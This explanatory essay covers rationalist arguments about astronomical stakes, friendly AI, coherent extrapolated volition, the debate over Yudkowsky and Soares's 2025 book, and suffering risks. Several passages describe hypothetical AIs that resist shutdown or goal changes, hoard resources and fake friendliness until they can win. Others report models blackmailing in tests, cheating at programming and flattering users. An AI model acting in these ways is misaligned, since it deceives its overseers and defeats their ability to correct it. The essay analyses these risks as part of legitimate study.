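# Suffering risks and friendly AI in the rationalist community: the arguments, and the criticism of how they are used

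## The rationalist community and its reasoning about very large stakes

The rationalist community is a movement centred in the San Francisco Bay Area that formed around a handful of blogs in the late 2000s. Its members try to reason better than people ordinarily do, using probability theory and research on cognitive bias, and many of them believe that advanced artificial intelligence could end human life. Two ideas about AI took shape in and around the movement. Friendly AI is the proposal that a machine far more intelligent than any human must have goals that reliably match what is good for humanity. A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a possible event that would cause far more suffering than has ever existed on Earth. Both ideas concern outcomes so large that ordinary goods look negligible beside them. Critics, including some members of the community, say this kind of reasoning has harmed people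 who took it literally.

### From a blog to a community

In November 2006 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson became the main contributors to a new group blog, Overcoming Bias. Over the next three years Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences, a long series of essays about how human judgement fails and how to repair it. The essays rely heavily on Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for how much evidence should shift a belief. In February 2009 he moved them to a new community site, LessWrong. In a 2013 survey of 1,636 LessWrong readers, a quarter had found the site through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel that Yudkowsky published online in instalments. That year Scott Alexander, a LessWrong contributor, launched the blog Slate Star Codex, and much of the community's attention moved to it.

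Yudkowsky's interest in AI is older than any of these sites. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute to speed up AI development. He then came to fear what a superintelligent machine might do, and from 2005 the institute worked on that danger instead. It took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013. For most of its history MIRI, based in Berkeley, studied how to design a friendly AI. It now campaigns for an international halt to work on machines smarter than humans.

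The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) began in 2012 as a spin-off of MIRI. It taught the themes of the Sequences in workshops on reasoning and habit, and had run about sixty of them by early 2020. In 2016 CFAR announced that it would focus on the thinking skills of people who work to reduce the risk from AI, which brought its purpose close to MIRI's.

The community also overlaps with effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, using evidence and impartial reasoning. About 22 per cent of respondents to a 2016 LessWrong survey called themselves effective altruists. In a 2014 survey of effective altruists, 31 per cent said they had first heard of the movement through LessWrong, though that share had fallen to about 8 per cent by 2020.

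LessWrong is an online forum like many others, but the rationalist community in the Bay Area is more like a village, where many members share houses and some share employers. Lightcone Infrastructure, a Berkeley nonprofit, runs both LessWrong and Lighthaven, a conference campus. According to Ozy Brennan's magazine investigation *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), the first rationalist group house, Benton House, was meant to recruit talented young people. Brennan interviewed ten people who had been close to troubled groups and talked with others who knew the early community. Brennan is a rationalist, and the interviewees included former partners and friends, which gave unusual access but is also a reason to treat the results with some care. Brennan judges the community "remarkably functional" overall, with much gossip and a good deal of mutual support. But it has also hosted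 perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, and some of those seriously harmed their members.

### Expected value when the stakes are astronomical

Rationalist reasoning about very large stakes starts from the standard concept of expected value. An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A rescue with a one-in-ten chance of saving fifty people has an expected value of five lives, so by this measure it ranks above a rescue that will certainly save four.

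Nothing in the method limits the size of the numbers. Suppose that 10^15 people (a million billion) will live in the future if humanity survives, and that some project would lower the chance of losing all of them by one in a million:

10^15 lives × 10^-6 = 10^9 lives

The project is worth a billion lives in expectation, about an eighth of everyone now alive. A programme certain to save a million people would be worth a thousandth as much. Almost any ordinary good would be worth less than the project, even if the project's effect were a hundred times smaller.

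The best-known version of the argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines an existential risk as a danger that could either wipe out Earth's intelligent life too early or permanently ruin most of its chances of a good future. By the second half of this definition, a civilisation that survives but stagnates for ever, or that reaches its full technological powers in a dismally flawed form, has also suffered an existential catastrophe.

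Bostrom estimated that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, at least 10^16 lives of normal length are possible. Lowering existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point (10^-8) is then worth 10^8 lives, a hundred times the value of saving a million people. He regarded 10^16 as the conservative estimate, since it leaves out space travel and minds that run on computers. Including them raised it to 10^52 lives. Even if that figure had only a one per cent chance of being right, he argued, reducing the risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point would be worth far more than a billion lives.

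### What the calculation assumes

Bostrom explicitly assumed that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that it makes no difference when a life occurs or whether the person already exists. Many people reject the last assumption. Someone who thinks we owe nothing to people who may never exist will count only the roughly eight billion alive today. On that view, a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of extinction is worth about 8,000 lives, which is a great deal of good but on the scale of other good causes.

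The calculation also needs a probability, and nobody can measure a one-in-a-million change in the chance of something that has never happened. Bostrom conceded that most existential risk lies in speculative scenarios to which no rigorous method assigns precise probabilities. By "probability" he meant the confidence that a reasonable observer would have on present evidence. The uncertainty extends to whether a project does good or harm, as well as how much. A project meant to make AI safer might speed up AI's arrival, and the harm would then be multiplied by the same vast number. Rationalists call a person or project "net negative" when they expect the total effect on the future to be harmful.

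The argument also assumes, less obviously, that if humanity survives this danger, it will go on to enjoy a long future. The philosopher David Thorstad criticises this assumption in a paper that Riley Harris explains in *Summary: High risk, low reward*. If the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent in every century, humanity can expect to survive about four more centuries, far fewer than the ten million in Bostrom's calculation. Averting disaster in this century then mostly leaves people facing the same risk in the next. In one version of the model, each century is worth more than the last by a fixed amount *v*, and cutting this century's risk *r* by a fraction *f* is worth *fv/r*. With *r* at 20 per cent, that can never exceed five times the value of the present century. Thorstad concludes, to most people's surprise, that the case for reducing existential risk is stronger when the risk is lower.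 The value is astronomical only if the danger is concentrated in the near future and falls to almost nothing afterwards. Some rationalists expect this because they think a friendly AI would protect humanity from everything else.

Finally, the calculation takes for granted that people ought to maximise expected value at all, however small the probabilities become.

### The objection from tiny probabilities, and the reply

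One of the sharpest criticisms of that last assumption came from inside the community. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. Even 3^^^3, with one arrow fewer, is a tower of exponents (three to the power of three to the power of three, and so on) more than seven trillion levels high. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but a short phrase can name a very large number, so the number of victims can grow much faster than the threat loses plausibility. An agent that multiplied the number of victims by the probability of the threat would therefore hand over the money. Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of "rationality" than pay. He also admitted that he could not say what rule justified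 refusing, and he worried that an AI built to do this multiplication would lack the instinct that made him refuse.

The obvious fix is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. A later LessWrong post, *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, looked for a principled way to do this but acknowledged that any threshold would be a bit arbitrary.

Philosophers who defend multiplying probability by value reply that every alternative is worse, or at least no better. One argument starts with a certain good and repeatedly lowers its probability by one per cent while making the prize a thousand times larger. Most people will think each step an improvement. After a thousand steps the chance of winning is about one in 23,000, and after two thousand it is roughly one in 500 million. If each gamble is better than the one before, the last is better than the certain good. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox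 for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, showed that every theory must accept one of three unattractive results. A reckless theory recommends giving up any sure thing for a minute chance of something enormous. A timid theory allows someone to pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. A third kind of theory denies that if A is better than B, and B better than C, then A is better than C. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, argued for the reckless option, partly because those who reject it may find that their choices ought to depend on remote events that they cannot affect, such as events in ancient Egypt.

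None of this obliges anyone to pay the mugger, and Beckstead and Thomas called all three results unpalatable. But it does mean that no one can dismiss the argument from astronomical stakes merely because it has strange implications.

Many rationalists would add that their case does not depend on tiny probabilities of disaster, because they expect AI to cause human extinction unless people make heroic efforts to prevent it. But one person's work, donation or loyalty makes only a tiny difference to the chance of extinction, and that difference is what matters when someone is deciding what to do with their life.

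### From an argument to a way of life

Bostrom offered his conclusion as a rule of thumb for impersonal altruism, and wrote that there clearly are moral ends other than preventing existential catastrophe. Strict consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on how good its consequences are, leaves less room for such exceptions. Promises, rules and personal ties count only through their effects, so a strict consequentialist who accepts the calculation has no separate reason not to act on it.

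Most people who find an argument like this convincing don't change what they do. Rationalists prize two virtues that are meant to get people to act on the arguments that convince them.

"Taking ideas seriously" is the habit of noticing what else must change when one accepts a new belief, and then changing it. The LessWrong reference page *Taking Ideas Seriously* contrasts this with a scientist who applies strict standards of evidence at work but never thinks to apply them to religion or politics. One early LessWrong writer described reading about the dangers of AI, leaving a job in Los Angeles and moving to Berkeley to work for the Singularity Institute. The page also warns that the habit can leave people open to convincing but wrong arguments if they lack the skill to evaluate them. Keeping beliefs separate allows inconsistencies, but it also stops one bad idea from affecting all the others.

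"Agency" means acting effectively to achieve one's goals. In the community's everyday use, it includes a willingness to use unusual means or break rules. The related term "heroic responsibility" means being ready to get something done even though it is nobody's assigned job and society may be pushing back. The LessWrong post *Heroic responsibility is morally neutral* points out that the villain of a James Bond film also has plenty of it.

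Brennan does not think either virtue is bad in itself, and credits them with some successes: rationalists were right about COVID-19 while others were saying that masks did not work, and they were among the first to warn about AI. But Brennan argues that people know the results of ordinary behaviour well because so many have tried it. Someone who acts on an unusual theory gives up that protection, so it matters very much whether the theory is true.

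### Two criticisms

One criticism is that these arguments lead people to distrust outside institutions. If the future of humanity is at stake, and universities, governments and companies are ignoring the danger or adding to it, their judgement on anything related seems to deserve little weight. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew people in two of the troubled groups, told Brennan that rationalists often think both society's conduct and its ordinary trust in experts are badly mistaken, and conclude that they should work things out for themselves. Some then reach worse conclusions than the ones they rejected. Others see that they cannot do better alone and look for somebody who can. "They do outsource their thinking to others," Taylor said, "but not to the typical authorities." These people no longer rely on society's means of catching errors and have not developed their own.

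This claim is stronger than saying that rationalists disagree with experts, which they sometimes do with good reason. To support it, the critics need to show that the arguments make people less able to notice when they, or those they follow, are wrong.

The other criticism is that leaders and peers can use the arguments to coerce people. Any sacrifice one person can make is finite, and the future is close to infinite by comparison. Once a group accepts that a particular leader or project may affect the outcome, this comparison can justify asking for any amount of money, sleep or obedience. Friends can also sincerely tell one another that a personal failing means more lives will be lost in the future, and people can tell themselves the same thing. Several of Brennan's interviewees named consequentialism as one of the riskier ideas to take seriously. Brennan adds that many people who believe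 in the danger lack the skills to work on AI directly, so they attach themselves to any project that seems likely to help, which makes it harder for them to refuse what they are asked to do.

Both complaints have a rival explanation. Many scholars who study abusive groups look mainly to isolation, lack of sleep, threats and a manipulative leader, and treat the beliefs as secondary. People who depend on one small circle for work and housing are easy to mistreat whatever that circle believes. Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that in their own cases the beliefs were the core of the problem. But the same beliefs have done people good. Mike Blume arrived at Benton House depressed and out of work, and got himself out of bed by reflecting that the whole future of the observable universe depended on his learning to program. He learned, recovered, and now works as a programmer and gives money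 to charity. One interviewee doubted that the rationalist cases need a special explanation, since abuse and even murder occur everywhere, and these cases may only attract more notice because the justifications are so unusual.

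## The argument for friendly AI

The argument for friendly AI concludes that people must learn how to give a superintelligent machine good goals before anyone builds one. It has six steps:

1. Machines can become far more intelligent than any human.
2. Intelligence does not determine goals, so a very intelligent machine might want almost anything.
3. Most goals give a machine reasons to gather resources and to stop people from changing its goals.
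4. Human values are complex, and a machine that follows a simplified version of them will do things that people would hate.
5. The first superintelligent machine may settle the future for good.
6. Its goals must therefore be right before it becomes superintelligent.

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used the term "friendly AI" for systems that can make plans in the real world and whose actions help humans and do not harm them. He ruled out designs that are safe only because the machine has limited intelligence or false beliefs, since they would fail as the machine improved. He also thought it unwise to rely on controlling such a machine by force, so its own goals had to be friendly.

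### Intelligence without human motives

Yudkowsky gave several reasons to think that human intelligence is not the upper limit. Human brains are all about the same size, so people must divide any task too large for one brain, and they cannot pass thoughts directly to one another. A machine could add hardware, run on components much faster than neurons, and rewrite its own program. He observed that nobody replaces a human worker with ten chimpanzees, and that many humans may be just as poor a substitute for one much better mind. These reasons make superhuman intelligence plausible, but they do not show how far machine intelligence can advance or how soon.

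Bostrom later called the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal the "orthogonality thesis". "Intelligence" here means skill at finding ways to reach a goal, whatever the goal is. A machine might understand human morality perfectly and use that understanding only to predict what people will do.

In 2001 Yudkowsky reached a similar view by thinking about evolution. He argued that kindness, loyalty and ambition are complicated products of natural selection, though they seem simple to us because everyone has them, and that they won't appear in a program by themselves. A machine would also have no inborn selfishness or resentment, and he dismissed the film plot in which AIs rebel against their makers as a projection of human psychology. Since an AI's goals have to come from somewhere, he thought its designers should supply them.

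The thesis is modest. It concerns only which minds are possible, and leaves open which goals a machine will probably have, since those depend on how people build and train it. Some people who reject the wider argument accept the thesis. In a reply to a list of Yudkowsky's premises, published by Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan readily agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". Some philosophers have a reason to disagree, because they think anyone who truly grasps a moral truth will be moved by it.

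According to Goertzel's *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, the AI researcher Omohundro argued in 2008 that any advanced AI would very likely aim to be rational, protect itself, acquire resources and preserve its utility function, the rule by which it scores possible outcomes. These aims follow from almost any other goal. For example, a machine that cares only about making paperclips would have reason to stop its programmers from making it care about staples instead, because it can foresee that the change would lead to fewer paperclips, which is bad by the standard of its current goal. It would have the same reason to avoid being switched off, and it would seek more metal, energy and computing power because they would help it make more paperclips.

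Such a machine would not need to hate people to kill them. In the list that Econlib published, Yudkowsky pointed out that human bodies contain atoms that could become paperclips, so leaving people alive would mean fewer paperclips. He added that the machine would have a motive to persuade its programmers that it was friendly, and to hide its real goals until it was almost certain of success. If that is right, good behaviour during testing is weaker evidence of friendliness than the programmers would hope.

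This reasoning applies best to a machine that plans far ahead and has a goal it can always pursue further. Controlling more resources, such as a power station, would do little to help a program that answers a question and then stops. Bostrom's early paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* warned that artificial intellects could be autonomous agents. How autonomous they are will depend partly on what developers decide to build, and developers have commercial reasons to build systems that carry out long tasks on their own.

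### Why simple goals go wrong

If a machine will pursue its goal this thoroughly, small mistakes in the goal matter a great deal. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the example of an AI trained to make people smile, which might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. An AI whose goal is to have a reward button pressed might fill it with records of enormous rewards.

He also imagined designers who are much more careful and give the machine a short list of moral principles. Treat human values, very roughly, as a sum of separate parts, one for each thing people care about:

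U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x)

Here *x* is a possible future, and 245 only stands for "hundreds". Suppose the designers copy the first ten parts perfectly into the machine and omit the rest. The machine will then count any future that is slightly better on those ten as an improvement, even if it is terrible on the other 235. If safety is among the ten and liberty is not, the machine will give up all our liberty for a little more safety. Yudkowsky admitted that human minds do not actually use utility functions. The formula shows only why leaving a value out is worse than giving it slightly too little weight. People who study s-risks especially fear near misses, in which a machine has most human values right but gets an important one wrong.

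In a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophes, Yudkowsky (2006) warned that the greatest danger of AI is that people "conclude too early that they understand it", and cited a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard as an example of technical failure. Hibbard (2006) answered in *Reply to AIRisk* that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, with one particular algorithm. Hibbard wrote that reinforcement learning only separates a machine's motives from its means of achieving them, and that Yudkowsky made the same separation himself. This is a fair defence of reinforcement learning as a framework, though the designers still have to choose what to reward.

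Yudkowsky gave a more hopeful reply in his own work of 2001. When a sceptic describes an AI that destroys humanity while trying to solve a maths problem, he argued, the story is frightening because everyone in the audience can see that this is the wrong way to help. If designers could build a machine that fully shared people's ability to see this, he thought, they might not need to compromise at all. Today's language models can already identify turning people into paperclips as wrong. Supporters of the argument reply that knowing what people would object to is different from caring about it, which is the orthogonality thesis again.

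### Whether there is only one chance

Engineers usually get things wrong at first and then fix them. The argument for friendly AI depends on their being unable to do so here, and the usual reason given is that AI could advance too quickly. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom suggested that reaching human-level AI looks much harder than getting from there to superintelligence, and that the last stage might take days rather than years.

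Yudkowsky had another reason to expect one machine to end up in charge. He considered a future in which each new superintelligence governs its own territory. Most might be good, but if new ones kept appearing, one would eventually attack its neighbours. He compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up. If defence were stronger than attack, the result could be worse still, because a cruel ruler could create and torture trillions of minds and nobody could break through its defences to stop it. He therefore expected a friendly AI to become a kind of operating system for the whole solar system, mostly invisible, that would step in when someone tried to harm another being.

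Hanson and Yudkowsky argued at length about this on Overcoming Bias in 2008. Hanson expected improvements in AI to come from many teams and spread between them, as they have in the rest of the economy, so that no single project would get far ahead of the others. On his view, a badly designed AI could do a lot of damage, but other people and other AIs would still be able to respond. The claim that an AI's goals must be right the first time depends heavily on which of them is correct.

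People can also accept every step as plausible and still disagree widely about the conclusion, because the uncertainties multiply. *What are the odds?* (2025) discusses a model with four ways for humanity to survive. AI might stop improving for technical reasons (T), people might choose to stop developing it (C), its goals might turn out to be safe (A), or humans might manage to oversee it (O). Disaster happens only if all four fail:

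P(disaster) = P(not T) × P(not C, given not T) × P(not A, given neither T nor C) × P(not O, given none of the others)

If each of the four safeguards has an even chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is one in sixteen, or about 6 per cent. If each has a 90 per cent chance of failing, the risk is about 66 per cent. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show how people who agree on the structure of the argument can reach estimates that differ tenfold. Even a 6 per cent risk would justify a lot of work on safety, though not telling people that they are almost certainly going to die.

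### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as a way for an AI to work out human values if nobody can write down a complete list of them. The AI would predict what humanity would want if people knew more and were wiser, and act on that prediction.

Yudkowsky began with a man called Fred who wants a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but would not help him. Yudkowsky used "volition" for what Fred wants in the deeper sense, which here is box B.

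In Fred's case one fact is enough. For larger questions, the AI would start with a model of each person's mind and predict how that person would choose with more knowledge and more time to think. It would also consider the kind of person they wish to be. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but says it is to protect others. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by his plan if he hated Steve less. The AI would leave the murder out of Fred's volition. It would then predict how people would influence one another as they changed, because people don't work out their values in isolation.

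Yudkowsky wanted the AI to keep track of several ways these predictions could go wrong. "Spread" is how unpredictable a person's future wishes are, "muddle" is how much those wishes contradict one another, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. The AI would then look for wishes on which many people's volitions agree. It would also consider how strong and clear the wishes are, so a strong and clear wish held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. If the overall result was too chaotic, the AI would ask a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

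Yudkowsky intended CEV as an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure and not a permanent government. It would first work out which procedure humanity would prefer, then replace itself with that one. This is why he rejected the simpler plan of giving each person their own wish. An individual procedure could not be used to switch to a different one, as a collective procedure could, so any mistake in its rules would be permanent.

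It also explains why he wanted to include everyone. He asked what he would advise al-Qaeda to do if its members were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. He would tell them to consult the wiser future wishes of the whole world rather than trust their present beliefs. They would presumably give him the same advice, so he ought to follow it. He wrote that the programmers were ordinary people and deserved no larger vote than anyone else.

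### The Last Judge

The programmers might still get the design wrong, so they would naturally want to check the predicted outcome before letting the AI act. Yudkowsky saw a difficulty in this, because even a good future will probably contain something that horrifies us. An American from 1800 who saw the year 2000 might be glad that slavery was gone but disgusted by marriages between black and white people. Yudkowsky did not think the past should have a veto over the future.

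His tentative solution was a "Last Judge", someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the predicted result and answer only yes or no. The judge could stop the AI but could not edit the outcome. After a refusal the programmers could try another reasonable design, but if they kept trying until they liked the result, they would be choosing the future themselves. He suggested a limit of about three tries, which would give them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence. He was unsure whether a Last Judge would be necessary, and he thought one would be difficult to set up safely. Ziz LaSota, the blogger around whom one of the troubled groups formed, later made her own use of the idea.

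Yudkowsky admitted that CEV has a serious weakness. If most people's volitions turned out to be selfish, they might vote to ignore the kinder minority, or to let anyone with a computer create innocent minds and torture them. He did not forbid this with a bill of rights because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong, and he thought that imposing them would amount to taking over the world. Without one, the only protection against a selfish majority would be the Last Judge, so everyone's safety might depend on one person's yes or no.

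The paper described what Yudkowsky wanted but not how to achieve it. Goertzel thought that proving an AI friendly might be impossible and would probably require dramatic advances in mathematics. Yudkowsky considered debate about the results of CEV a distraction from this work. He announced that members of his mailing list could argue about what sort of world CEV would create only if they donated to the Singularity Institute, at ten dollars for 48 hours or a thousand dollars for a permanent pass, though anyone could point out a problem for free. In his later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, he is more cautious, and proposes trying CEV with a very advanced AI only if its makers are "extremely confident" that they can give it complicated goals.

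### Who should build it

The six steps leave open who should do the work. In 2001 Yudkowsky added several claims that favored giving it to a small group of experts rather than to governments or academic committees.

He argued that delay would make things worse. Faster computers reduce the skill needed to build an AI but not the skill needed to make it friendly, so eventually someone who does not understand the danger will be able to build one. He thought a ban would not help, because computers would keep improving and the lead would pass to countries that ignored the ban, then to smaller groups, and perhaps eventually to a lone programmer. He wrote that if humanity were united enough to give up AI, it could more easily end world hunger.

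He thought regulation was little better. He expected a legislature or committee to choose rules that sounded strict but did not work, such as unbreakable laws for robots. He thought even good rules would be hard to enforce, like a law requiring programmers to write well-organised code. Programmers who understand the idea will try to do it anyway, and the law can only make the rest produce code that looks right. In his view, a review board of distinguished scientists would help only if at least one of the leading projects was less competent than the board. He preferred to trust that the cleverest researchers would have the most advanced projects.

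That left "selective support", his term for choosing the technology you want and trying to speed it up. The Singularity Institute did this through its own friendly AI project and by trying to persuade other researchers, neither of which required winning an election first. In the published version of his chapter on global risk, Yudkowsky (2008) made a related distinction between strategies that need everyone's cooperation, those that need a majority's, and those that a group can carry out alone if it is able and well-funded enough. He thought friendly AI might belong to the last kind.

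Some of these claims support distrust of outsiders more than others do. If a law cannot stop AI, the group has reason to do something besides lobbying, but it can still ask outsiders to check its work. The claim that outsiders cannot tell good work from bad is more worrying, because a group that believes it can easily dismiss criticism and may have no way to discover its own mistakes. Yudkowsky did not go quite that far in 2001. He wanted his theory to circulate widely among academics, and he preferred informal pressure to official requirements, in a setting where people could judge a project freely.

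He also warned against concluding that a group is safe because it is more careful than its rivals. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, one of the Sequences, he described realising that even the best available project could kill everyone. He thought that people who said safety work would let a careless competitor win found losing more real than making a fatal mistake. This warning and the rule that programmers get no special vote put real limits on what a small group may do, but the group has to enforce those limits on itself.

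The argument does not need this step, because someone can accept all six premises and conclude that governments should regulate AI or ban the most dangerous kinds. MIRI now draws roughly that conclusion. It did technical research for years and kept much of the work secret for part of that time. In December 2020 it announced that its main line of research since 2017 had largely failed. In January 2024 it said it would now prioritize policy and public communication, because it thought researchers were very unlikely to solve the problem in time.

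The international halt that MIRI now campaigns for is close to the policy that Yudkowsky called practically impossible in 2001. His beliefs about what a superintelligence would do have changed much less than his hopes of building a friendly one first. Supporters of a halt still have to answer his old objections, since some country or company may refuse to stop. They point out that training the most advanced systems now takes huge data centres, which governments can find more easily than a programmer in a basement. That may give them some years, but it will help less if the cost of training falls far enough.

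### The dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

As part of MIRI's turn to the public, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book restates the argument for AI systems whose goals nobody writes by hand. Companies train these systems by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts millions or billions of numbers to improve a model's performance. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who found enough to eat, but it would have been hard to predict from this that their descendants would love ice cream. They think it is just as hard to predict what a trained AI will want once it has more power, and very unlikely that it will want what we do.

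Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote one of the most detailed replies, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They have an interest in the outcome because they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics tell them that their work will destroy the world. They say that evolution is a poor comparison because it can change only an animal's genes, which contain far less information than its brain and nothing that it learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts the network itself, and they think it is more like human learning, which often has predictable results. For example, a child raised where everybody considers it wrong to lend money at interest will very probably think so too.

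This is a strong objection to the analogy, but it gives less support to the claim that developers will get what they want, because a model learns from what its training rewards, and the people who design the training can make mistakes. Barnett and colleagues accept that models flatter users and sometimes cheat to get a high score. They find both concerning, but do not think such faults show that an AI will kill everyone.

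The two sides also interpret the same incidents differently. Yudkowsky and Soares see signs of "alien drives" in cases where Anthropic's Claude models blackmailed people in tests or cheated at programming, xAI's Grok praised Hitler's ideas, and chatbots encouraged users' delusions. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are human failings, and that most models rarely do these things. They seem right that the incidents do not show alien motives, but a superintelligent machine could be dangerous without them, just as an ordinary selfish person with that much power would be.

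They disagree more deeply about whether humanity has only one chance. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people can test their ideas only before an AI is able to defeat humanity, but the ideas have to work afterwards. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect a sharp line between the two periods. They expect that AIs, like Microsoft, will for a time be hard to control but unable to take over the world, and that people can notice and fix problems during that time. They note that OpenAI's models became much easier to direct between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that slow progress would not help, comparing AIs to captive dragons that will roast their owners when they grow up, however slowly they grow. The critics answer that dragons do not exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would help.

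There is a better argument behind the weak one about dragons. Fixing weaker AI systems helps only if the same fixes work on stronger ones. Some will, and gradual progress gives people more chances to find out which. But it cannot guarantee that an AI that behaves well while humans can stop it will still behave well when they cannot.

Barnett and colleagues also complain that no observation seems to count against the theory. Millions of people use AI every day, and the models are rarely, if ever, caught plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that companies have trained them to seem friendly, so friendly behaviour proves little. The critics compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings in biscuits plans to poison the office. They call the book's method closer to theology than to science because it relies on long chains of reasoning about immensely powerful beings nobody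 has seen. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of their essay objected that Barnett and colleagues were accepting only one kind of evidence. Others replied that the charge applies to both sides, since those who expect a good outcome often make the same short-term predictions as those who expect a disaster.

Bayes' theorem can be used to measure how strongly the friendly behaviour counts as evidence of friendliness. Suppose a model with hostile goals would behave well in 90 per cent of tests and a truly friendly one in 99 per cent. One good result favours friendliness by only 1.1 to 1, but fifty independent good results favour it by more than 100 to 1. If the hostile model is clever enough to behave exactly as a friendly one would in every test until it can win, even a million good results favour neither hypothesis. A weak hostile model should slip more often, so a good record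 is more reassuring when the model is weak. Barnett and colleagues were writing about the models of November 2025, and their evidence is less informative about later models that are better at noticing tests and keeping secrets.

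## What a suffering risk is and why some people rank it first

The argument for friendly AI is mostly about whether humanity will survive. But humanity could survive into a terrible future. Yudkowsky, for example, worried about rulers who might create trillions of minds and torture them, which many people would consider worse than extinction. People who study suffering risks (s-risks) want to prevent such futures, and some of them think this matters more than ensuring that humanity survives.

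### Two definitions

An s-risk is usually defined as the risk of an outcome with severe suffering on a cosmic scale, far more than has existed on Earth so far. Daniel (2017) defined it this way in *S-risks*, a talk he gave at an effective altruism conference in Boston for the Foundational Research Institute, which later became the Center on Long-Term Risk. This is a very high bar, since Earth's past includes every war and famine and, if animals count, hundreds of millions of years of hunger and disease.

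The other definition of an s-risk, which David Althaus and Lukas Gloor used in the 2019 revision of the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), is a risk of suffering in "cosmically significant amounts". An amount is significant if it is large relative to the suffering we should expect in the future. They count only suffering that people today can do something about.

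The two definitions can classify the same event differently. If all the suffering on Earth so far is one unit and we expect a million units in the future, an event that adds a hundred units is an s-risk by Daniel's definition. But it adds only one ten-thousandth to the expected total, so it hardly matters by the revised definition. The revised definition is more useful to somebody deciding what to work on, but it makes the category depend on forecasts, so two people who agree about what an event would involve may disagree about whether it is an s-risk. Daniel's definition, which compares an event with Earth's past, is simpler and has remained popular.

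Both definitions count suffering without subtracting happiness from it. Knutsson (2025) points out in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering* that writers on s-risks generally count a future as an s-risk even if many lives in it go well, as long as a vast number of others involve severe suffering.

### How s-risks differ from extinction

Bostrom classified risks by scope, which is how many individuals they affect, and severity, which is how badly they affect each one. A fatal car crash is severe for its victim but has a small scope. Human extinction has a much larger scope, because it prevents all future generations. Daniel placed s-risks beyond extinction on both scales, because they could affect sentient beings throughout the universe and give them lives worse than not existing. He compared the severity of s-risks to that of factory farming, and gave the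 example of chickens in battery cages.

S-risks overlap with existential risks, which include extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's potential. A quick extinction that left no suffering behind would be an existential catastrophe but not an s-risk. A regime that tortured most of a galaxy's inhabitants forever would be both.

Some s-risks are not existential risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of a future with 10^35 happy individuals in which some event creates 10^25 unhappy ones. The unhappy individuals would number roughly a hundred trillion times as many as all the humans who have ever lived, but the happy ones would outnumber them ten billion to one. Many people would call this future a triumph and regret its flaws, but the event would still count as an s-risk, because the usual definition covers events that cause more suffering than has ever existed on Earth.

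The difference affects what people should work on. Daniel imagined a way to make any superintelligent AI shut down after a thousand years. This would do little to prevent extinction, since the AI could kill everyone before then, but it would stop suffering from continuing for billions of years. Shelters that help people survive a disaster, by contrast, make extinction less likely without reducing future suffering, and Althaus and Gloor worried that a civilisation rebuilt by survivors might have worse values than the present one.

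### Where the idea came from

Althaus and Gloor credit the essayist Brian Tomasik with essentially coining the term. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011, revised several times up to 2019), Tomasik asked what would happen if humans or their successors colonised space. He estimated about a 70 per cent chance that this would cause more suffering than it prevented. The estimate ignored happiness, so someone could accept it and still want to colonise space.

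Tomasik's main reason was that intelligent beings would have far more energy to use. Life on a planet captures only a tiny fraction of the light from its star. A civilisation that captured most of it could run many more minds than biology can support, and unless very few of them suffered, total suffering would rise. He also rejected the common argument that humanity should keep going because our descendants will know more and can stop if they find that expansion is bad. He replied that they might know and carry on anyway, just as many brilliant people today know how farm animals suffer and still eat meat.

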